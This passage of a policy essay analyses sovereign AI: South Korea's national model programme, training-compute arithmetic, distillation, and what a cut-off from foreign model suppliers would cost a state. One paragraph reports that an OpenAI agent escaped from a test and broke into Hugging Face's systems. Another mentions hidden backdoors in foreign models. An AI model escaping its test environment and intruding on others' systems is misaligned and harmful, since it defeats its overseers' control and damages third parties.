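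Companies' own figures call for some caution. In June Upstage reported a score of 44.4 on the index for a preview of Solar Open 2, according to DigitalToday, but in August the model scored 37. On 1 December the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the project had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign AI services. ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026) reports the claim but does not describe the test behind it. SK Telecom, Kakao and KT will launch free public services built on Korean models on 15 December, which should let ordinary users judge the models for themselves.

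The goal has become more modest. In October, Bae told parliament that the third round aimed to bring the models closer to the open-weight models used around the world (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Any ministry can already download those, so the case for Korea's own models rests mainly on their Korean-language skills and their value as insurance in case developers refuse to supply theirs.

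### The arithmetic of a training run

The computing for a training run follows from a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Active weights are those the model uses for each token. Each one takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change takes about four more.

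Take a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The training run would take about 6.4 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the 10^26 at which China's draft export controls would apply. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run would take 1.6 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 4.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $9 million. With 4,096 chips and no interruptions, it would finish in about six weeks.

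SK Telecom's plan for its first model in the contest provides a check on the rule. According to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the company expected to have 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days. At 3.84 × 10^14 operations a second each, the chips could do 2.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. The rule gives a minimum of 2.0 × 10^24 for the model's 33 billion active weights and 10 trillion tokens, so the plan allowed about a quarter more than that. SK Telecom later raised the number of chips to 1,536.

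All the Korean models in the next table use mixture-of-experts designs, so only a small share of their weights is active at a time. The last two columns show the rule applied to the published sizes, with the same chip speed and price as before.

| Model | Total weights (billions) | Active weights (billions) | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Operations (10^24) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
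| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 688 | 33 | 8.2 | 1.6 | $2.3 million |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 250 | 15 | 12 | 1.1 | $1.5 million |
| Motif 3 (Motif) | 314 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 1.0 | $1.4 million |

A.X K2 used the most computing of the three models but scored lowest. Chips still limited what the teams could try. SK Telecom had a pool of about 16.2 trillion tokens but only enough computing to train on half of it.

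### Two other public efforts

The dense model in the example has the dimensions of Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. By the rule, training it took over six times as many operations as training Motif 3. The Swiss team left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, while Korea paid publishers and broadcasters for material. Because Apertus comes with its data and code, it is the most useful of these models to another state that wants to learn to train its own.

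The United Arab Emirates began with a foreign model and then replaced it. In September 2025 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a state-founded university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Think, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. It was a 32-billion-weight model made by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so it would have failed the Korean rule. The institute then trained its own 70-billion-weight base model, K2-V2, and rebuilt K2 Think on it in January 2026. Starting with Qwen gave the institute a working product while it prepared its own base, which seems a sensible order for a state not yet under pressure.

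### Why the whole bill is larger

The rule covers only one successful pretraining run. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million, roughly ten times the figure in the table. Chip prices may explain part of the difference, because newer chips can cost more than $2 an hour. But at $4 an hour the run would cost under $3 million, so about four-fifths of the estimated total went to other computing, such as experiments.

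According to Motif's report, the team compared designs on smaller models of about 10 billion weights. During the main run, the router that assigns tokens to experts sometimes collapsed in the early layers, and the engineers had to replace it with a copy from a neighbouring layer. Afterwards they built a preliminary assistant model to find its weaknesses, then went back to the pretrained model and restarted the instruction training. They then trained seven specialist models and merged their skills into one.

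Staff and data add to the cost of computing. Motif has fewer than 30 people, so if each cost $200,000 a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, its staff would cost less than $6 million a year. Motif got most of its training text free from Nvidia, whereas the government's data purchases in the first round alone cost three times Motif's computing bill.

Motif is also a poor guide to what a state should budget, because it was the best of six teams. Nobody knew in advance which team would do best, and the ministry failed to recognise afterwards that Motif had. A state that funded a single team might have got LG's result instead. The programme's $350 million budget is a better estimate of the cost of finding a good team, though it also pays for the finalists' work in 2027.

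That money does not buy a lasting place near the frontier. SK Telecom published A.X K2 about seven months after A.X K1. Upstage avoided some of the repeated work by copying 2.3 per cent of Solar Open 2's starting weights from its own previous model. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), a slightly smaller test model started this way reached the same early stage of training with 58 per cent of the tokens it otherwise needed. The test covered only the first 20 billion or so tokens of a run of 12 trillion, so the saving over a whole run may be much smaller.

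The government decided in the autumn that this scale was too small. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the government will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from 2027 in a separate project to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese ones. Of that, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for data. The chip budget comes to about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably covers servers and other equipment too. Participating companies must match the state's money, which could bring the total to about $7 billion.

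Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that Korea needs both projects, because companies and agencies would prefer the stronger model once it exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Bae answers that industry also needs cheaper, specialised models, while the large one is for problems such as cyber defence. That is reasonable if the cheaper models do something in Korean that a fine-tuned foreign model cannot. Otherwise, adapting a foreign model, as Singapore does for tens of thousands of dollars in chip time, is much better value until suppliers refuse to provide one.

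Training its own models also leaves a state dependent on chip makers. Kan and colleagues note that Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory but has no large-scale maker of leading AI chips. Its two AI chip start-ups are well behind Nvidia. A government that stopped Nvidia from selling to Korea could delay the 2027 project regardless of what model developers did, though it could not easily stop training on chips already installed.

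### Distillation as a shortcut

A state can save much of this work by distilling a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. If its engineers collected 2 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, the 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The engineers would train on less than a thousandth as much text as Motif used in pretraining. They would still need a pretrained model to start from, so distillation mainly replaces the later and more experimental stages.

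In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but the American developers' terms forbid using it to build competing models. It is unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. In November an American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters they thought it was one cause among several.

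Developers of hosted models can make distillation harder. They refuse customers in some countries and close accounts whose questions look like bulk collection. They also show users only a summary of a reasoning model's steps, because another model learns more from the full steps than from the final answer. A patient customer can still collect material by spreading the questions over many accounts, but it costs more and is of lower quality.

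These defences do not work for open-weight models, because whoever holds the weights can see everything the model produces, including the probability it gives to each possible next token. A state that has lost access to American hosted models can therefore still train its own models on the outputs of the best open model it can download.

Distillation cannot make a state's model much better than the model it learns from. Suppose a state's model solves 50 of 100 test problems and a foreign model solves 80. Distillation might raise the state's model to 75. If the foreign developer then releases a model that solves 90 and refuses the state access to it, the state can collect more answers from the old model, but its own model has already learned most of what they contain.

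The Korean teams partly got round this by training their own teacher models. Motif trained six of its seven specialist models by reinforcement learning, or rewarded practice. The seventh, for software engineering, learned from model-written solutions that had passed the program's tests. Motif then distilled all seven into the final model. Each specialist was better at its own subject than the general model it taught, so the final model still had stronger models to learn from, but Motif had to pay for the training that made them stronger.

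This works best where a machine can check the result, as with code that must pass a test or an equation with a known answer. For reports and spreadsheets, Motif had to use a language model as the judge, so the quality of the training depended on that model's judgement. If every supplier refused to serve a state, it could still use Motif's method to improve its model at coding and mathematics. For work that only a better model can judge, it would have to rely on the best one it had downloaded before the refusal.

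## What a cut-off would cost a state today

South Korea is paying to guard against a developer refusing one state its next open-weight model while supplying everyone else. No developer has done this yet. Suppliers have instead withheld permission, hosted access, timely repairs, or new releases for all users.

| Case | What suppliers withheld, and who did so | What the user kept | Cheapest response | When the loss mattered |
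|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A hosted model; the US government | Nothing | Switch | At once |
| The Pentagon and Claude, 2026 | Consent to two uses; Anthropic | Installed copies | Switch | It did not, but moving took eight months |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Permission for military use; Meta | Llama | Stay | No visible loss |
| Llama, 2025–26 | New open models for 16 months; Meta | Llama 4 | Switch | Within a year |
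| gpt-oss, since 2025 | A successor; OpenAI | gpt-oss | Stay for clerical work, otherwise switch | Within about a year |
| China's draft controls, 2026 | Nothing yet; Beijing could stop new weights | All published weights | Keep copies and a second supplier | Not yet |
| Singapore's SEA-LION | Nothing; AI Singapore chose to move | Its text, tests and staff | Switch | No loss |
| SGLang's flaws, 2026 | Prompt repairs; the maintainers | The full code | Repair it oneself | Within weeks |
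| South Korea's own models | Nothing; the programme is a precaution | Foreign open weights | Adapt a foreign model | Not yet |

Only the users of Fable 5, who held no weights, felt the cut-off immediately. People who held weights had about a year before it mattered much, and by then another supplier had a better model. No state has yet been refused by every supplier at once, so any figure for the effect of that is an estimate.

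### The gap on the day of the cut-off

A state's starting position depends on how good the open models are when the supply stops. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each leading open model lags by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

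If closed models keep improving at the same pace, each month without a new release puts a state another month behind them. A state that holds Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about four months behind after one month, 15 months behind after a year and 39 months behind after three years.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a somewhat different lag, averaging four months between January and late May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese developers may now fall up to nine months behind because the United States has restricted their access to rented chips and American companies have made distillation harder. If that happens, a state will lose less if Chinese developers cut it off, because the releases it misses will be worth less.

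The gap is wider in hacking and network defence. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments' AI institutes in July. On 41 recent flaws in a browser component, the model never took full control of the program, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. In a simulated company network, it completed all 32 steps of an attack in one of ten tries, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less out of them.

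If developers cut a state off for a year, its network defenders would be using a model 18 or 19 months behind the best. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many attack steps as the best model from 18 months earlier.

### What three services would lose

Suppose a state has downloaded several leading open models by early December 2026 and gets nothing newer from whoever cuts it off. It runs three services on an American open model. One sorts letters, one answers questions about benefits rules that change every year, and one looks for flaws in government networks. The table gives the figures for this example and marks the invented ones as assumed.

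| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a service to another Western model | $3.4 million | The rough estimate for one version of SEA-LION |
| Moving a service to a Chinese model | $10 million | Assumed, to allow for longer security checks |
| Building a model as good as the best open ones | $3.5 billion | South Korea's public budget for its 2027 project |
| Letter sorting: loss per year, for each year the model is out of date | $0.1 million | Assumed |
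| Benefits advice: the same | $2 million | Assumed, equal to 40 extra staff at $50,000 to check answers |
| Network defence: the same | $30 million | Assumed, equal to 15 more break-ins at $2 million each |

A model is "out of date" here by the time between it and the one the state would otherwise have had. After T years of refusal, that is T years. The yearly loss starts at zero and rises steadily, so its average is half its final value:

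loss from staying = (yearly loss for each year out of date) × T² ÷ 2

For benefits advice over three years, the cost is 2 × 9 ÷ 2, or $9 million. Because the time is squared, three years cost nine times as much as one.

The example also assumes that the state already has the chips, that the inference engines remain free to download, that it can switch without delay, and that American and Chinese models are equally good. Each cell below gives the cheapest response and its cost in millions of dollars.

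| Service | Length of refusal | One Western developer refuses | All Western developers refuse | Chinese developers refuse too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter sorting | One month | Stay, under 0.1 | Stay, under 0.1 | Stay, under 0.1 |
| | One year | Stay, under 0.1 | Stay, under 0.1 | Stay, under 0.1 |
| | Three years | Stay, 0.5 | Stay, 0.5 | Stay, 0.5 |
| Benefits advice | One month | Stay, under 0.1 | Stay, under 0.1 | Stay, under 0.1 |
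| | One year | Stay, 1 | Stay, 1 | Stay, 1 |
| | Three years | Switch, 3.4 | Stay, 9 | Stay, 9 |
| Network defence | One month | Stay, 0.1 | Stay, 0.1 | Stay, 0.1 |
| | One year | Switch, 3.4 | Switch, 10 | Stay, 15 |
| | Three years | Switch, 3.4 | Switch, 10 | Stay, 135 |

In the first month, the loss is the same whoever refuses. Over three years, the three services together lose about $7 million if one developer refuses, $19 million if all Western developers do, and $144 million if Chinese developers also refuse. Network defence accounts for $135 million of the $144 million, so the total depends heavily on the $30 million assumption and would be far lower for a state with little worth attacking.

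The low figures for the other two services have some support outside the example. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), the research firm RedMonk argues that the test for a model is whether it is good enough for practical work, and that open models reached that level between April and July 2026. A state cut off in December would already hold models that pass this test.

Building its own model is never a state's cheapest response here. Over three years, it would pay for itself only if the state lost about $780 million a year for each year its defensive model was out of date, and this estimate ignores the time it takes to build. South Korea's cheaper programme, at about $350 million, produced models weaker than the best Chinese open ones, which a state that was cut off would already have.

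Further training of a model the state already holds costs much less. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work. At most three dozen engineers and scientists did it in three months, and the final run cost under $450,000. The total cost was about $40 million, most of it for research and engineering that the company can reuse. The model's average score on the company's own tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, ahead of the newer Kimi K3 at 75.7. The team did not rely on large-scale distillation, so a state cut off by every supplier could use the same method.

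Spending $40 million to avoid a $9 million loss makes no sense for one benefits service, but the project might pay for itself if five or more similar services shared the model. The project would probably help the network defenders less, since the model's coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

Assuming an immediate switch understates the cost to the state. If moving the defence service took eight months, as the Pentagon's move away from Claude did, the state would lose another $6.7 million while it waited, twice the cost of the move itself. It would also need enough chips to run the replacement model. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national system for running such models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A state that has to buy that system after the refusal will pay much more to switch than the table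 suggests.

Chinese developers might also be the only ones to refuse. A state running Kimi K3.1 Pro should then keep it until American open models catch up, which would happen in late February 2027 if they stay 177 days behind the closed ones. From then on, the state's models would be about 84 days behind those it would have had from Chinese developers. At the assumed rates, that delay would cost the state about $7 million a year in network defence and about half a million in benefits advice.

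### How every supplier could refuse at once

Nobody can keep published weights from just one state, so to cut it off, every developer would have to stop publishing new open models. Criminals who rely on open models would then be stuck with the same old ones as the state. The $135 million loss therefore applies mainly when attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service or people who get into hosted models through false accounts, have better models than the state.

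A state could lose both its American and Chinese sources of models without Washington and Beijing cooperating. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes how each government was considering its own limits on Chinese models in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if a government regulates which foreign open models its allies may use, it could end up controlling both their main supply and their fallback. If an American ally agreed to give up Chinese models and later fell out with Washington, its network defenders would lose $135 million over three years instead of $10 million, even if Chinese developers were still publishing.

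### Do open weights end dependence?

A government can make it illegal for its companies to use or host an open model, as Washington was considering in July 2026, and many ministries depend on such companies. A commentary published that month by CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. That is true of a file on a ministry's own machines, but not of a model that such a company hosts for the ministry.

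The July letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed makes the narrower claim that open weights let customers avoid lock-in to one provider and keep what they have built. The example supports this, since a service refused by one developer at worst has to move to another. Mark Zuckerberg went further, saying that open source prevents centralisation, according to The Tribune's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*. Open weights have spread the use of AI much further than its production. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China.

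Some supporters argue that open models are now nearly as good as closed ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached more than 90 per cent of closed models' performance. Raschka's scores of 337 and 368 give a similar figure, 92 per cent. That may be good enough for a tax office. But Kimi K3 failed on all 41 browser flaws, while closed models managed about half, which suggests that a small average gap can hide a large gap in a particular skill.

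A defender can sometimes do better with the weaker model. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The safety filters of closed models could not distinguish the victim from the attacker, so Hugging Face ran the open model GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, according to a commentary in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah (2026). A state that held an old open model would have had the same option.

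Others think open weights shift dependence to whoever releases the next model. Thorbecke made this point about Beijing, which she thinks spent two years making the world dependent on cheap Chinese models. In the Indian newspaper Mint in October 2025, Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, made a similar argument about American companies. He interpreted OpenAI's safety paper on gpt-oss to mean that an open model is safe only if it stays behind the frontier. If every developer followed that rule, he wrote, Indian companies would eventually have to rent the abilities they needed from American laboratories, which could cut them off.

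Matthan's fear has not come true for general work, because Chinese developers did not follow the rule and the overall gap is about three months. It is closer to coming true for hacking skills, which network defenders need most, because the gap there is wider and Moonshot deliberately weakened its newest model.

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, take a middle position. They call an older model "a floor, not parity" and advise governments to use two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and to store an open model's weights at home with enough chips to run them. Some critics say that export controls always leak, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that users will get round any single point of control. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls can fail slowly, and that a state suffers real harm in the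 meantime. As a rough guide, the three services in the example would lose $16 million if a refusal by every supplier broke down after a year, and $144 million if it lasted three years.

*Project Greenhouse* (2026) sets a stricter standard, defining sovereignty as being able to build, run and maintain AI without an outside provider's continued cooperation. Open weights alone do not meet it. The paper adds that retraining a model to behave well on tests does not prove that it has no hidden backdoors, which is one reason to budget extra for checking a foreign model. The standard is useful for deciding what to learn, but a state that required it for every service would pay to build its own systems even where staying with a foreign model costs almost nothing.

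*Sovereign AI* (2025) fits the evidence better. It treats sovereignty as managing interdependence, with a trade-off between control and openness to foreign models and research. On that view, a state could reasonably use a foreign model to write letters and pay for more independence in network defence.

The Daily Sabah commentary argues that sovereignty lies in owning the process by which a model learns from an institution's work. This is sound advice about records, because an institution can use its corrected answers and test questions to train any later model. The commentary also counts the fine-tuned weights as a lasting store of the institution's knowledge, but AI Singapore's experience suggests otherwise, since it carried over text rather than weights to each new base model.

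Buying a "sovereign" system from a vendor does not necessarily end a state's dependence on AI developers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports a warning that such offers can hide reliance on American technology. A ministry can check whether the system would keep running if the vendor left, and whether its own staff could then replace the model.

### Governments that press their own developers

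A government with authority over a developer can also respond to a refusal by forcing the developer to supply it. This limits the developer's leverage, because a refusal can do no more harm to the government than forcing the developer would. The Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic but changed suppliers instead, and it ended up in court for punishing the company, so pressuring a developer has drawbacks even for the US government.

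The US government has since gained more control over American AI developers. A June 2026 executive order set up government review of advanced models before release. Other leading companies have also reportedly accepted government approval of the customers for their strongest systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Tech Policy Press calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no comprehensive federal AI law backs it, and expects the government, not the companies, to decide which uses are too dangerous.

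This weakens a developer's leverage over foreign states as well as over its own government, because a foreign government can appeal to the US government. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a deal for a large computing campus. A developer that disliked what the Emirates did with its models would have to take that deal into account.

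The foreign state may not be better off, because it now depends on a government that can direct many suppliers at once.

Using the power to withhold models can also hurt the government that has it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says countries worried about losing American models may turn to Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny others GPS in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, although its governments had been American allies for decades. An American threat to withhold models could similarly lead other countries to fund a non-American supplier, which would weaken later threats.

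Most states have no leading developer to pressure. Matthan suggests that India instead use the size of its market as leverage and ask American companies to place copies of their closed models in Indian data centres, where an agreed third party would hold them in escrow. India would then be in much the same position as the Pentagon, which has installed copies of Claude.

France can press Mistral, and South Korea can press the three companies left in its contest. Either government could probably make a domestic company keep supplying models for letters and benefits advice, but it could not make those models as good as the best American or Chinese one. Its network defenders would miss that quality.
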